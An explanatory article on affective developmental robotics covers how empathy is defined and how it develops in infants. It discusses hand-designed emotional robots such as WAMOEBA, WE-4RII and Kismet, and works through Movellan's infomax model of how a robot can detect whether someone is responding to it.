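# Affective developmental robotics: attempts to grow empathy in robots

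## Empathy, infants and learning robots: the background

Researchers in affective developmental robotics try to build robots that develop emotional abilities roughly as infants do. Each robot starts with a few simple drives, a body, and a person who responds to it, and the researchers hope that something like empathy will grow from there. Minoru Asada, a roboticist at Osaka University, named the field in *Towards Artificial Empathy* (2014).

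Researchers want to know whether concern for others can grow out of such beginnings or whether a designer has to write it in. Many learning programs are trained to increase a numerical score, so a designer can write it in by adding a fixed empathy reward, a term in the score that rises with an estimate of someone else's welfare.

Asada's reason for having robots develop empathy is practical. In earlier robots, a designer specified how the machine should show empathy in a particular situation, and Asada thinks that abilities made this way are limited and hard to carry over to new situations. Lim and Yalçin (2026), in *Your Robot Will Feel You Now*, give a different reason, authenticity. A theme-park castle can look right, but it is more convincing if craftsmen built it with eighteenth-century techniques, and people may likewise find a robot's empathy more authentic if it developed the way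 human empathy does. An experiment could test Asada's claim by putting both kinds of robot in unfamiliar situations. The authenticity argument is mostly about what people would accept as genuine, and a robot whose empathy developed in a humanlike way could still treat people badly.

### The empathy terms

A boy trips in a playground, scrapes a knee and cries. A girl of about the same age is standing nearby.

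A person may start to cry when someone else is crying, without knowing where the feeling came from. This is emotional contagion, and it takes no understanding of other people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy*, people experience the emotion primarily as their own. Asada gives the example of a mouse that has watched another mouse receive electric shocks along with a tone. It later freezes at the tone, though it has never felt a shock.

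If the girl feels upset and knows that the upset is the boy's, she has emotional empathy. This requires the self-other distinction, the ability to tell her own actions and feelings from another's. Her attention also has to stay on the boy, so she does not have emotional empathy if his crying reminds her of her own bad morning and she becomes sad about that instead.

Cognitive empathy means working out what the boy feels or thinks by taking his perspective. The girl sees that his friends are watching, imagines standing there herself, and concludes that he is more embarrassed than hurt. She may feel nothing while doing this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions the term because writers often use it for any knowledge of another's mind, however acquired. Under that loose usage, someone who knows that a woman has been diagnosed with depression and infers from a textbook that she is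 sad has cognitive empathy. So does a program that looks up emotions in a table, which is why the stricter sense, which requires perspective-taking, is more useful for robots.

Finally, the girl may feel sorry for the boy and want his knee to stop hurting, without feeling pain or fear herself. This is sympathy, which developmental psychologists often call empathic concern. It can grow out of emotional empathy, but recognizing without emotion that the boy needs help may be enough. Shared feeling can also make the girl focus on herself. If the crying overwhelms her, she may cover her ears and leave, a reaction psychologists call personal distress.

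Older robot papers do not always use these terms in the same way. *Why Not Artificial Sympathy?* (Asada, Nagai and Ishihara, 2012) illustrates empathy with a doctor who infers a patient's distress from knowledge and experience and then operates, and sympathy with a doctor who cannot operate because the patient is the doctor's own child. It describes sympathy as a direct mapping of one person's state onto another's, without reasoning. In the terms above, this is emotional empathy, or contagion if the self-other distinction is missing. Two years later, Asada judged those definitions imprecise and adopted the ones neuroscientists use.

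### What infants do, and when

Psychologists disagree about how children develop empathy, which complicates any attempt to have robots develop it the same way. In the older account, which is mostly Martin Hoffman's, emotional contagion comes first and concern for others appears only in the second year, once the child can tell self from other. Researchers usually test that ability by putting a dab of red on the child's nose and placing the child in front of a mirror. At around 18 months, children begin to touch their own nose instead of the reflection.

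Paulus, Becher and colleagues (2024), in *When do children begin to care for others?*, followed 127 infants and tested them at 6, 10, 14 and 18 months. The mother and an experimenter each pretended to be in pain, and as a control the experimenter also laughed. The infants' reactions to crying and laughing differed only slightly and inconsistently in the first year, but clearly in the second. At six months, infants who scored high on "concern" also tended to be distressed themselves, which looks more like emotional contagion than concern.

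By contrast, *Caring babies* (Davidov, 2020) studied 165 Israeli infants and reported signs of concern from the age of three months that grew only modestly afterwards. Paulus and colleagues object that the coders in this line of work counted very small signs, such as a slight furrow of the brow, which could equally be surprise, and that the control condition, a mother reading aloud, was too calm to rule that out. The objection seems fair, since a laughing adult is sudden and arousing like a hurt one and makes a better comparison. Still, failing to find a difference at six months does not prove that infants feel no concern at that age, particularly when they have so few ways of showing it.

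Comforting is stronger evidence of empathy than a concerned expression. Vreden, Buryn-Weitzel and colleagues (2025), in *Early empathy development*, had adults fake small injuries in front of infants in rural Uganda (44 infants) and around the English city of York (49). In the control condition, the adult had the same accident but stayed neutral. At nine months, 16 per cent of the Ugandan infants and 9 per cent of the British ones patted, hugged or otherwise comforted their mother when she seemed hurt. At 18 months the figures were 37 and 25 per cent, and in the control condition they never rose above about 5 per cent. Comforting does therefore occur in the first year, though only ten infants in the study offered it at nine months. The amount of facial concern an infant showed at nine months did not predict whether that infant would offer comfort at 18 months, and the two may not measure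 a single developing ability.

Even contagion may be less simple than it looks. Jensen, Vaish and Schmidt (2014), in *The emergence of human prosociality*, point out that newborns cry when they hear another infant cry but not when they hear a recording of themselves, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that newborns cannot tell the two apart at all. They also describe an experiment in which children of 18 and 25 months looked concerned for an adult whom someone had just harmed, even though the adult showed no distress that the children could have caught. Vaish (2009) suggests that some form of affective perspective-taking may explain such sympathy.

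The idea that infants develop emotional contagion first, then self-other distinction, then concern is a contested hypothesis. Roboticists who build this sequence into a machine are adopting that hypothesis.

The evidence for the caregiver's role is somewhat firmer. Paulus and colleagues found that maternal sensitivity, meaning how well a mother notices, interprets and responds to her child's signals, correlated positively with the child's concern for others in the second year. This doesn't show that sensitivity causes concern, since genes shared by mother and child could contribute to both.

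### Developmental robotics

A researcher can give one of two identical robots a responsive caregiver and the other an erratic one, then compare how they develop without genetic differences confounding the result. Nobody may do this experiment with infants. This is a large part of the appeal of developmental robotics, the wider field from which Asada's programme comes. Its central idea goes back at least to 1950, when Alan Turing suggested that it might be easier to build a machine with a child's mind and educate it than to build an adult mind. Much of the field deals with seeing, moving and speaking. *From Babies to Robots* (Cangelosi and Schlesinger, 2018), for instance, uses early word learning as its featured example.

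The field aims to develop a theory of how infants develop and to build better robots. Asada describes a cycle that should serve both aims. Researchers build a computational model from findings in neuroscience and psychology, and simulate whatever real hardware cannot do, such as growing a body. Then they test the model against real humans, animals or robots and revise it. Alongside this cycle, they use brain imaging and run experiments with people, in which a robot can play the infant and behave exactly the same way every time.

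Suppose the hypothesis is that infants learn what a smile means because adults smile back at happy infants. The modeller has to define what "happy" is inside the machine, how the machine sees a smile, and the rule by which it links the two, all of which a verbal theory can leave vague. The modeller then runs the model with a simulated adult, and later with a real one. If it learns, it will also yield predictions that psychologists can test, perhaps that an infant whose caregiver smiles at random will learn more slowly.

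Two further commitments shape the models. The first is embodiment, the view that the body is part of the explanation because it determines how a robot can interact with the world, and so what it can learn. The second is that much of the structure in what a robot learns comes from other people. For emotion in particular, Asada and colleagues proposed that designers specify as little as possible and leave the robot as much room as possible to learn through interaction. The designer still has to choose the drives, the sensors and the learning rule, so the difference between "grown" and "written in" is one of degree, and one has to check what was built into each robot.

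*What do we learn about development from baby robots?* argues that robots complement ordinary experiments in psychology and neuroscience, where researchers can study only a few variables at once. If a robot comes to behave like an infant, its mechanism is sufficient for the behaviour, but infants may use a different one. The aims of engineering and theory can also diverge, because a shortcut that no infant could take is useful to an engineer but teaches a theorist nothing about development.

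### Four technical ideas

Most of the robots need some representation of feeling, and the common choice is a plane that the psychologist James Russell proposed in 1980. One axis runs from displeasure to pleasure and the other from sleepiness to high arousal, and each emotion has its place: excitement is pleasant and aroused, boredom unpleasant and drowsy. A robot's internal state is then a pair of numbers. If both axes run from −1 to 1, the crying boy might sit at (−0.8, 0.8) and a cheerful, calm robot at (0.4, 0). Contagion becomes simple arithmetic, in which the robot's state s moves some fraction k of the way towards the state o that it observes:

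s ← s + k(o − s)

With k = 0.5, the robot's emotional state becomes (−0.2, 0.4), which is mildly upset and more awake. Two axes leave out much of what distinguishes emotions. Fear and anger, for example, are both unpleasant and aroused, so they lie close together on the plane although they lead to opposite behaviour. Asada treats the two axes as a possible starting point for infants and asks how distinct emotions such as happiness and anger develop from them.

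Hebbian learning, after the psychologist Donald Hebb, strengthens the connection between two units that are active together. If x and y are the activities of the two units and η is a small learning rate, the connection weight w changes by

Δw = ηxy

Let x be 1 when the robot sees a smile and y be 1 when its own pleasure is high. If a caregiver smiles whenever the robot is pleased, the weight w grows each time, and eventually the sight of a smile alone raises the robot's pleasure, though nobody has told it what a smile is. In this basic form, the weights never shrink as long as activities are positive, so working models add decay or a ceiling.

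Reinforcement learning is learning from reward, a number that tells the program how well things are going. The program tries actions and comes to prefer those that bring the most reward over time, with later reward usually counting for less. A robot that receives +1 whenever a person looks at it may find out that babbling makes people look, and will babble. One common method keeps an estimate V(s) of how much reward lies ahead from each situation s. (Here s stands for the whole situation, not only the feeling.) When the robot passes from s to the next situation s′ and receives reward r, the estimate changes by

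ΔV(s) = α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

where α is a learning rate and γ, between 0 and 1, discounts the future. The designer chooses what r measures. This is the place where a fixed empathy reward would go.

The bracketed term in that formula is the difference between what the robot now has reason to expect and what it expected before. This is a kind of prediction error, the difference between what a system expected to sense and what it sensed. Prediction error also applies to sights and sounds. If a robot commands its arm to rise and sees an arm rise as predicted, the error is small, and the robot has some reason to treat the arm as its own. The error is large if an arm moves when the robot has sent no command.

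### Three meanings of empathy in a robot

People who say that a robot has empathy may mean that it recognises what someone feels, that its own state changes because of what someone feels, or that it acts for that person's good. A robot can do any one of these without the others. (People's feelings for a robot are a separate matter. Paiva, Leite and Boukricha (2017), in *Empathy in Virtual Agents and Robots*, distinguish agents that respond to a user's emotional situation from agents that lead users to respond to theirs, and for the latter a trembling lip may do.)

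A robot in a playground can pick up a boy's crying through its microphone and label the sound as distress. This is recognition, and it doesn't require anything else in the machine to change. Today's large language models do something comparable with words. Lim and Yalçin find the models' linguistic empathy impressive, but observe that these models, like the older hand-built agents, address the expression of empathy and not the feeling.

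Suppose the robot has an internal state, and the crying pushes that state towards displeasure, as in the arithmetic above. Contagion and emotional empathy are responses of this kind. The robot may have no label for what it hears, and it may or may not do anything for the boy.

Jensen and colleagues are firm that, in humans, knowing how another person feels is not the same as caring. For example, people see that a homeless man needs money and walk on, and a sadist understands the victim's pain perfectly well. Sharing the feeling is not the same as caring either, because someone who merely shares it is motivated to relieve their own distress, which they can do by leaving. Similarly, if a robot learns to keep its displeasure low, and hearing crying raises it, then rolling out of earshot works as well as fetching an adult and probably takes less effort.

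Acting for the boy's good therefore requires that his welfare guide what the robot does, not just that the robot's behaviour happens to benefit him. This is the part of sympathy that one can look for in a machine. Jensen and colleagues suggest a way to look for it in their criticism of a well-known experiment in which rats opened doors to free other rats from tubes. The free rat could not get away from the distressing sight, so it might have opened the door to end its own discomfort, or it might simply have been curious. Studies of altruism in human adults give participants a way to leave. A researcher can do the same with a robot by giving it an easy way to lower its own displeasure and seeing whether it still goes to the boy.

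Even if a robot passed that test, we would not know whether it feels anything. Lim and Yalçin ask what distinguishes a robot with a low battery from a robot that feels bad about its low battery, and there is no agreed answer. We also would not know where the robot's concern came from, since a robot with a fixed empathy reward might pass as easily as one raised by a caregiver.

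## Robots with emotions designed by hand, 1990s to 2005

Designers wrote emotions directly into the first emotional robots, mostly so that people would find the robots easier to understand. These robots had no caregiver to raise them and no reward signal tied to anyone's welfare. *Deep Emotion* (2021) describes a surge of such work around 2000, when Sony was launching its robot dog Aibo. In Japan, the number of papers on the subject began to fall in about 2008, two years after the first Aibo line ended, but the number in English-language journals did not fall.

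### WAMOEBA and self-preservation

At Waseda University in Tokyo, Shigeki Sugano and Tetsuya Ogata tied a robot's emotions to how well it kept its own body in working order, because living things try to preserve themselves. The first version of the robot, described in *Emergence of mind in robots for human interface* (1996), evaluated colours and sounds by this standard and displayed its emotional reactions as colours.

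The next version, WAMOEBA-2, measured its battery voltage, battery current, circuit temperature and motor temperature. According to Waseda University's *WAMOEBA Group*, a function fᵢ turns each reading xᵢ, together with its rate of change ẋᵢ, into a danger score, and the robot uses the worst of them:

D = max fᵢ(xᵢ, ẋᵢ)

A nearly full battery scores low. The score climbs steeply as the voltage approaches the minimum the onboard computer needs, and it also rises if the battery is overcharged. The robot uses the maximum score rather than the average, so a low battery score doesn't offset a high score from an overheating motor.

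Four "hormone parameters" (R-endorphin, R-adrenaline, R-noradrenaline and R-dopamine) then rise and decay in response to D and to changes in D. For example, more R-adrenaline speeds up the cooling fan, and more R-endorphin raises the pitch of the voice. If the motors get hot while the robot is exploring, it moves less and sends the spare current to the fan, so it seems tired and sweaty to an onlooker. Ogata and Sugano (2000), in *Emotional Communication between Humans and the Autonomous Robot WAMOEBA-2*, surveyed 126 visitors to a Tokyo robot exhibition and concluded that people found the robot friendly.

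Waseda University presents this as emotional expression without emotional parameters that depend on the designer's subjective judgement. That is partly right, since nobody wrote a "tired" routine, but the engineers chose the danger functions, the hormones and each hormone's effect on the body. By the laboratory's own account, they also tuned the movements by trial and error. Ogata and Sugano (2000), in *Experimental Evaluation of the Emotional Communication between Robots and Humans*, report that a later model, WAMOEBA-2R, learned the coefficients of the network that controlled its arms. This learning affected the robot's movement and left the emotion model as designed.

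Asada points out that the best action for such a robot is to sleep unless something disturbs it. Moving drains the battery and heats the motors, so a robot driven only to keep D low has no reason to get up. The real WAMOEBA-2 did explore, presumably because its designers had given it exploration as a separate behaviour. A sleeping robot would also have to wake now and then to charge, but with a charger within reach it would not need anyone.

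Asada concludes that animals, and humans especially, also act from intrinsic motivation, doing things for their own sake, as in play or curiosity. Self-preservation also gives a robot little reason for empathy. A crying boy has no effect on the robot's battery or motors, so the robot has no reason to care about him unless he is the person who charges it, and even then it needs him only to be well enough to do so. Researchers who later gave robots bodily needs and pain had to find a way to connect another's body to the robot's own.

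### WE-4RII

A second Waseda group concentrated on expression. Its robot WE-4RII was a humanoid upper body almost a metre tall, with 59 independently movable joints and features. In a doctoral thesis, Kazuko Itoh (伊藤 加寿子) describes how sights, sounds, smells and touches changed the robot's mental state, which it showed with its face, neck, lungs, waist, arms and hands. The mental model had three layers: emotion, which varied in pleasantness, arousal and certainty; mood, which varied only in pleasantness and arousal; and, beneath them, needs for food, safety and exploration.

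Miwa and colleagues, who developed the model, used second-order equations for the emotions in a 2003 paper. Equations of this type also describe a weight on a spring. For a single axis e and a stimulus that pushes with force f, such an equation reads

më + cė + ke = f

where m is inertia, c is damping and k is the pull back towards neutral. A robot with a large m reacts slowly to an insult and takes a while to get over it. With little damping, its emotion swings past neutral and back before it settles.

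Miwa and colleagues also added a learning system to WE-4RII, and Itoh (伊藤) gave the robot a memory that varied with its mood, appetite and arousal. But the designers had still decided which emotions and needs the robot had and what they looked like. Asada thought the engineering excellent and the expressions very rich, but observed that the realism of an interaction depended on the designer's skill.

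### Kismet

Cynthia Breazeal's Kismet, at MIT, was a robot head about one and a half times the size of an adult's, with movable ears, eyebrows, eyelids and lips. *Emotion and sociable humanoid robots* (Breazeal, 2003) describes its three drives: to engage with people, to play with toys and occasionally to rest. If nobody comes, the social drive drifts into an under-stimulated range, and Kismet looks bored and eventually sad. If someone comes too close or moves too fast, the drive goes into an overwhelmed range, and Kismet looks distressed. Kismet was modelled on the human infant. *Infant-like Social Interactions between a Robot and a Human Caretaker* (Breazeal and Scassellati) describes how an infant's emotions and drives help to keep its interaction with a caretaker suitable for learning.

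Kismet therefore has a reason to seek company, which WAMOEBA lacked, but Breazeal built that reason in. Kismet can also still satisfy its social drive without company. Once its fatigue passes a threshold, it sleeps, and all its drives return to their comfortable range.

When someone shakes a toy right in front of Kismet's face, feature detectors pick up its colour, size, speed and distance. Together they activate a "threatening toy" releaser, which is a hand-written test for a particular kind of situation. Breazeal gave each releaser three numbers between −1250 and 1250. For the threatening toy, these are 1200 for arousal, −1000 for valence (pleasantness) and −1000 for stance (the tendency to approach or withdraw). Stance separates anger (approach) from fear (withdrawal), which arousal and valence alone do not distinguish.

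Each emotion occupies a region of this three-dimensional space and collects the numbers that fit it. Its activation is

A = E + B + P − δ

E measures how well the current numbers match the emotion, and B is a constant that makes some emotions easier to trigger than others. P is a bonus for the emotion already active, which keeps the robot from switching rapidly back and forth between two emotions, and δ is a decay that returns the emotion to its baseline within seconds. Kismet's active emotion is the one with the highest activation, which in the example is fear. Kismet first looks frightened, and if the toy keeps coming, it closes its eyes and turns away. Breazeal set a lower threshold for the facial expression than for escape, which gives the person a chance to back off.

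An earlier version of Kismet averaged all the numbers. When the robot was tired and someone threatened it with a toy, the low arousal from fatigue cancelled out the high arousal from the toy, and the robot did not try to protect itself. Breazeal then replaced the averaging. Much of Kismet's good behaviour came from the designer finding failures like this and fixing them.

The same three numbers control the face. Kismet blends nine basic postures, of which six mark the two ends of each axis and three are special faces for anger, fear and disgust. The contribution of arousal, for instance, is

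C = αP_high + (1 − α)P_low

where P_high and P_low are the motor positions for very high and very low arousal and α, between 0 and 1, gives the current level. Breazeal showed pictures of seven expressions to 17 people, mostly twelve-year-olds, who had to choose among ten labels. They picked the intended one between 47 per cent of the time (fear) and 83 per cent (sorrow), where guessing would give 10.

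Kismet also reacted to tone of voice. A recogniser sorted speech into praise, scolding, calls for attention and soothing. Praise made the robot's state more positive, and scolding made the robot sad. Soothing and neutral speech were hard to tell apart, so Breazeal had Kismet treat speech as soothing only if the robot was already distressed. Five women, speaking five languages between them, tried to convey each kind of message. They all watched the robot's face and posture to see if they had succeeded, and repeated themselves until they had. Several felt terrible or guilty after scolding it.

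That is an empathic reaction by the women, not by Kismet. Kismet looked sad because Breazeal had given scolding a negative valence and low arousal. It was not copying any sadness in the women, who were acting annoyed. In one kind of exchange, the woman and the robot took turns lowering their heads further and further. Kismet was responding to her increasingly stern voice, though the exchange could easily be mistaken for shared feeling.

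Breazeal intended Kismet to learn from people. According to the design notes, joy should "eventually" reinforce behaviour and sorrow discourage it. But in the 2003 version, the designer still specified the emotional value of every releaser.

### First steps towards learning

From 2002, the Waseda group coded WAMOEBA-3's behavioural settings as "genes", had people rate the resulting movements, and bred new settings from those with good ratings. The ratings rose for the first few hours and then fell. The group attributes the fall to tiredness and boredom in the evaluators, who began to mark down movements they had liked before. The team then used a neural network to group similar genes so that people had fewer near-duplicates to judge, which kept the ratings up in the middle of the experiment. This process adapted WAMOEBA-3 to what people enjoyed watching, which did not require the robot to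 detect how anyone felt.

Breazeal's group went further with Leonardo, a later robot. As Lim and Yalçin describe it, Leonardo learned from the tone in which a person spoke to it, the exaggerated tone adults use with infants, that a Cookie Monster toy was "bad" and a Big Bird toy "good". A minimal rule for such learning moves the value v of the toy part of the way towards the value t of the tone:

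v ← v + η(t − v)

If the toy's value starts at 0, the tone is a stern −0.8 and η is 0.5, the value falls to −0.4 after one scolding and −0.6 after two. The robot can then react negatively to the toy even when nobody is speaking.

This rule has the same form as the one for contagion, and Leonardo does end up with some of the person's attitude, or at least the attitude the person is acting out. Nobody had to list the good and bad toys in advance, but the robot could learn which were which only because it already treated a warm tone as good and a harsh one as bad.

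Such a robot also has to work out which object the person is talking about. If the person frowns at a toy while the robot is looking at the door, the robot may learn to dislike the door. Hideki Kozima studied this problem with Infanoid, a robot with the upper body of a small child. It could make eye contact and then look where the person was looking, which psychologists call joint attention. In *Can a robot empathize with people?* (2004), Kozima and colleagues treated these abilities as groundwork for empathy. This is plausible, because a person's fear is much easier to understand if one can see the dog that frightened them. But joint attention alone would not give the robot any feeling about the dog or the person.

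### Asada's objection and a reply

Asada credits WAMOEBA and the WE robots with linking emotion to self-preservation or instinct, but objects that it is unclear how either could share an emotional state with a human. Designers had specified almost everything the robots did, which left them little room to learn to share emotions. Asada and colleagues had earlier compared the approach to classical AI, in which programmers write rules by hand, though they called the comparison an extreme view. They were discussing the two Waseda projects, but Kismet's releasers are open to the same criticism.

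One complaint about these robots is that they did not share people's feelings, and another is that they could not learn to. Hand design doesn't explain the first. Breazeal could have written a releaser for sad faces and given it negative valence and low arousal, and Kismet would have shown emotional contagion, becoming sad when it saw a sad person. This might have taken an afternoon. It is harder to write down in advance all the ways people show sadness, since some go quiet and others make more jokes than usual. A robot that learned from the people around it might pick up such habits, so the second complaint seems to me the serious one.

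In defense of hand design, these robots worked well in the situations they were built for. Kismet's job was to keep a friendly adult playing at the right intensity, and people with little or no experience of it could read its face and adjust to it. Hand-written systems are also easier to repair. When Kismet failed to escape from the toy, Breazeal could trace the failure to the averaging. Lim and Yalçin note that today's language models often lack the control and theoretical grounding of the older designs.

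The evidence for this reply comes from small studies. Only five women took part in the tone-of-voice sessions. One already knew the robot well, and all five were told what to express. The sessions support the claim that Kismet could take part in a short exchange. They don't show whether it could have coped with someone who came in upset about something else, since it had no releaser for that.

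## Finding out who responds: contingency and information as a drive, 1972 to 2025

A robot learning about feelings from people, without a designer's list of releasers, first has to find out who is responding to it. An infant has the same problem when it hears a radio, two adults talking to each other, its own babbling and a parent who answers it. Only the parent's voice has social contingency, a dependable link between what one does and how another responds soon afterwards. A robot with a drive to find such links would tend to find people, though it might not come to care about them.

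### Infants and things that respond

In 1972, the psychologist John Watson published an experiment in which two-month-old infants lay under a mobile with their heads on a pressure-sensitive pillow. According to *Infomax Control as a Model of Real Time Behavior* (Movellan, 2005), some infants could turn the mobile by moving their heads, while for others it moved regardless of what they did. After four daily ten-minute sessions and about 200 responses, the infants who could turn the mobile were moving their heads more than the others. They had also begun to smile and coo at it, as infants do at their caregivers.

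Watson concluded that infants recognise people by their responsiveness, perhaps more than by their faces. In an oral-history interview with the Society for Research in Child Development (SRCD, 2004), Watson described contingency as a signal that marks an object as social and triggers smiles and coos. On this account, infants first seek perfect contingencies, such as the one between moving an arm and feeling it move. At around three months they turn to high but imperfect ones, which other people provide.

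A simpler explanation is that infants smile because they enjoy making things happen. Watson, Hayes and Vietze's *Response-contingent stimulation as a treatment for developmental failure in infancy* describes an eight-month-old girl who had developed only as far as a typical six-week-old. She learned to turn a mobile by kicking, and at about the same time began smiling at the mobile and at her mother, which she had never done before. This fits the idea that control over the mobile triggered social behaviour, but a child enjoying herself for the first time might also smile at whoever is there. In the interview, Watson recalled what seems to be the same girl. He said her parents had started to put ribbons in her hair and treat her differently, but she remained severely disabled.

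Researchers have used mobiles in this way for over fifty years. In *Making the World Behave*, Sen and Gredebäck (2021) recount how the psychologist Carolyn Rovee-Collier tied her crying son's foot to his mobile with the silk belt of her dress and saw him kick more. In later experiments she used a ribbon, and when she moved it to the other leg, infants switched to kicking with that leg, so general excitement alone did not explain the kicking. But in *A computational model of infant sensorimotor exploration in the mobile paradigm*, Spisak, Tcaci Popescu and colleagues (2025) note that infants' detection of contingencies has proved harder to demonstrate in recent studies than the early literature suggested.

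Watson's idea also predicts that infants will treat a responsive object as social even if it looks nothing like a person. Movellan and Watson (2002), in *The Development of Gaze Following as a Bayesian Systems Identification Problem*, describe a test of this that they ran in 1986 with 28 infants of about ten months. Each infant sat on its mother's lap in front of a robot head, which was a box with abstract patterns on its sides. The head could flash lights, make sounds and turn. For half the infants, it responded when they vocalised or suddenly moved an arm or leg. Movellan watched them and signalled these moments to the robot with a joystick. Each of the other 14 got a replay of the lights, sounds and turns from a matched infant's session, so they had the same stimulation but no influence over it.

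Infants with the responsive robot vocalised or suddenly moved their limbs 10.33 times a minute, compared with 1.84 times in the replay group. Later papers describe this as five times as many vocalisations, though the count includes limb movements. The replay group soon looked bored, while one infant with the responsive robot laughed and "conversed" so loudly that a staff member came in to see what was wrong.

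The robot then turned to one side and stayed there for seven seconds. The infants who had played with the responsive robot looked the same way in 32 per cent of these trials, and the others did so in 18 per cent. The difference is modest and the sample small, but other researchers later found that 12-month-olds also follow the turns of a responsive object, and they think the infants credit the object with intentions. Movellan and Watson instead suggest that infants group things by how they respond, then treat a new member of a group like the old ones. Such a group might include some people, pets and toys, and leave out other people.

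### The infomax model

Some infants in the 1986 experiment seemed to be testing the robot. One of them, whom Movellan calls Baby-9, made a sound, watched quietly for several seconds and then made another. Most people who see the video think that by his third or fourth vocalisation, about 25 seconds in, he had worked out the robot was responding.

Movellan explained this with infomax control, which means choosing actions so as to gain the most information about something hidden, such as whether anyone is responding. After two versions in 2005, Butko and Movellan (2010), in *Detecting contingencies*, gave the model its fullest form. It describes a minimal robot whose microphone registers only sound or silence and whose loudspeaker is either on or off. The hidden variable S is 1 if someone is responding to the robot and 0 if nobody is. The robot's own vocalisations divide time into three kinds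 of window:

- In the self-feedback window, the microphone picks up the robot's own voice. The chance of registering sound in any one time step is K₁.
- In the reply window, a person who is responding would be likely to answer. The chance of sound is K₂.
- In the background window, which lasts until the robot vocalises again, any sound probably has nothing to do with the robot. The chance of sound is K₃.

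If S = 0, nothing special happens in the reply window, so K₂ = K₃. If S = 1, K₂ and K₃ are separate numbers. K₂ can be smaller than K₃, so a room that falls quiet whenever the robot speaks would also count as responsive. K₁ does not help determine S, because the robot hears itself whether or not anyone is there.

Butko and Movellan set the timing by recording four people, aged 4, 6, 24 and 35, as they answered a machine's sounds. Each time step lasts 0.8 seconds, and the reply window covers three steps, from 0.8 to 2.4 seconds after a vocalisation.

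The robot does not know the rates, and starts out treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If a window has so far contained p steps with sound and q steps without, the probability of that sequence, averaged over all possible rates, is

m(p, q) = p! q! / (p + q + 1)!

The robot then compares how well the two hypotheses explain what it has heard. With subscript 2 for the reply window and 3 for the background, the likelihood ratio is

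L = m(p₂, q₂) · m(p₃, q₃) / m(p₂ + p₃, q₂ + q₃)

The numerator uses a separate rate for each window, as expected if someone is responding, and the denominator uses the same rate for both, as expected if nobody is. By Bayes' rule, the odds that someone is responding are L times the prior odds, π/(1 − π), where π is the probability of a responsive person before the robot has heard anything. The robot then converts these odds into P, the probability that S = 1.

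The robot's remaining uncertainty about S is the entropy, measured in bits:

H = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂ (1 − P)

H is 1 bit when P is 0.5 and close to 0 when P is near 0 or 1. The reward at each moment is −H, so it is highest when the robot is nearly certain.

Suppose the robot starts with π = 0.5, so H = 1 bit. It vocalises once, then registers sound in all three steps of the reply window and silence in three background steps. The probability of this sequence is m(3, 0) · m(0, 3) = 1/4 · 1/4 = 1/16 if someone is responding, and m(3, 3) = 1/140 if nobody is. L is 140/16 = 8.75, which raises P to 8.75/9.75, or about 0.90. H falls to 0.48 bits, so a single exchange removes about half of the uncertainty.

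Butko and Movellan set π to 0.01 so that the robot would need a lot of evidence. With this prior, the same exchange raises P only to 0.08, and H rises from 0.08 to 0.41 bits. The robot is now less sure that it is alone, so its reward drops. Evidence reduces uncertainty on average, but surprising evidence can increase it. If the exchange happens again, P reaches 0.71.

### Why the robot speaks, and why it waits

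A "greedy" controller, which picks whatever action brings the most information in the next step, never vocalises. If it made a sound, it would hear only itself in the next step and learn nothing about S, whereas by staying quiet it may learn a little about the background. It therefore stays quiet at every step and never collects the reply-window data it needs to tell the two hypotheses apart. To choose to vocalise, the robot has to consider what it could learn several steps ahead.

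Butko and Movellan computed the best possible controller for a session of 40 steps, or 32 seconds. The result was a huge table listing what to do in every situation, which was hard to interpret, so they looked for a simple rule that would predict its choices in the middle of a session. One rule agreed with the table 98.5 per cent of the time. The robot vocalises only when the reply window is over and

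Var(K₂)/n₂ > 9 · Var(K₃)/n₃

Var(K) is the robot's current uncertainty about a rate, and n is the number of steps it has spent in that window. Var(K) is divided by n because one more observation matters less when there are already many. The robot therefore speaks when it is much less sure about the reply window than about the background, and otherwise listens.

In the worked example with one exchange, the robot has three steps of data from each window, so the two sides at first differ only by the factor of nine. If the background stays silent, the rule keeps the robot quiet until it has nine background steps, or about seven seconds of data.

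Butko and Movellan suggest that the factor is so large because the robot gives up more information by speaking than by staying silent. It learns nothing about S while it hears itself, and then has to stay silent through the reply window, when it can learn only about K₂. A silent robot can still choose to speak at the next step. The robot pauses after speaking, though nobody programmed it to take turns, because people take a second or two to answer and because it also has to learn how the room sounds when nobody is replying to it.

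### Baby-9, learning and a real robot

Baby-9 vocalised seven times in 43 seconds. The simulated robot, given a reply every time, vocalised six times. Gaps between vocalisations averaged 5.83 seconds for Baby-9 and 5.92 seconds for the robot. Movellan, in *An Infomax Controller for Real Time Detection of Social Contingency*, adds that the timing parameters came from the recordings of people, not from Baby-9, which makes the match more impressive. The simulated robot's P passed 0.5 at the fourth reply, after about 30 seconds, shortly after the point when viewers think Baby-9 had decided.

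The match is still weak evidence about infants. Movellan found no significant difference between the two sets of gaps (p = 0.94), but there were only eleven gaps, and Baby-9's ranged from 3.56 to 10.32 seconds, so the test could have detected only a large difference. Baby-9 was also chosen for his striking behavior. Most of the infants, as Movellan acknowledges, did not behave this way, and seemed apprehensive at first. The pauses may also have a more ordinary explanation. The box responded with lights and sounds, and infants are often quiet while watching a box flash.

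To test whether an infant could learn such a strategy, Butko and Movellan had a simulated infant learn by reinforcement, with −H as the reward, using the kind of value estimates described earlier. They estimated that an infant vocalises about 200 times a day, or 60,000 times in ten months. Within 60,000 vocalisations, the simulated infant learned to plan up to 12 steps, or about ten seconds, ahead. Learning to plan 20 steps ahead would have taken 700,000 vocalisations. The shorter horizon was enough, since the learned controller performed more than 99.5 per cent as well as the best controller with a 50-step horizon.

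This simulated infant learned when to vocalise. It already had the three windows, the variable S and the correct rule for updating P, and it used this model during learning to predict what it would hear next. Butko and Movellan show that the timing can be learned at a plausible rate, but they leave open how an infant would come to expect replies in the first place. Spisak and colleagues add that a brain probably could not carry out the full infomax calculation and would need an approximation.

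The controller also ran on a real robot, Robovie-M, a humanoid 29 centimetres tall. It made a short robotic sound, listened through its one-bit microphone, and took up an attentive posture when P was high and a bored one when P was low. Movellan's impression from demonstrations was that, in ordinary offices, the robot detected within three or four vocalisations whether someone was responding, and within seconds when a person had turned away to talk to somebody else. In noisy poster sessions it needed a few more vocalisations, and at one very loud conference people had to stand close and speak up. Nobody counted the robot's errors, so these impressions show only that the method is workable with very cheap sensors.

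In *A Barebones Communicative Robot Based on Social Contingency and Infomax Control* (2008), Tanaka and Movellan set out to fix a fault in Robovie-M. People who meet a robot tend to say hello first, but the robot's model did not account for this. It treated the greeting as an unexpected rise in background noise, for which the best response was to stay quiet and listen, so the robot did not answer the visitor.

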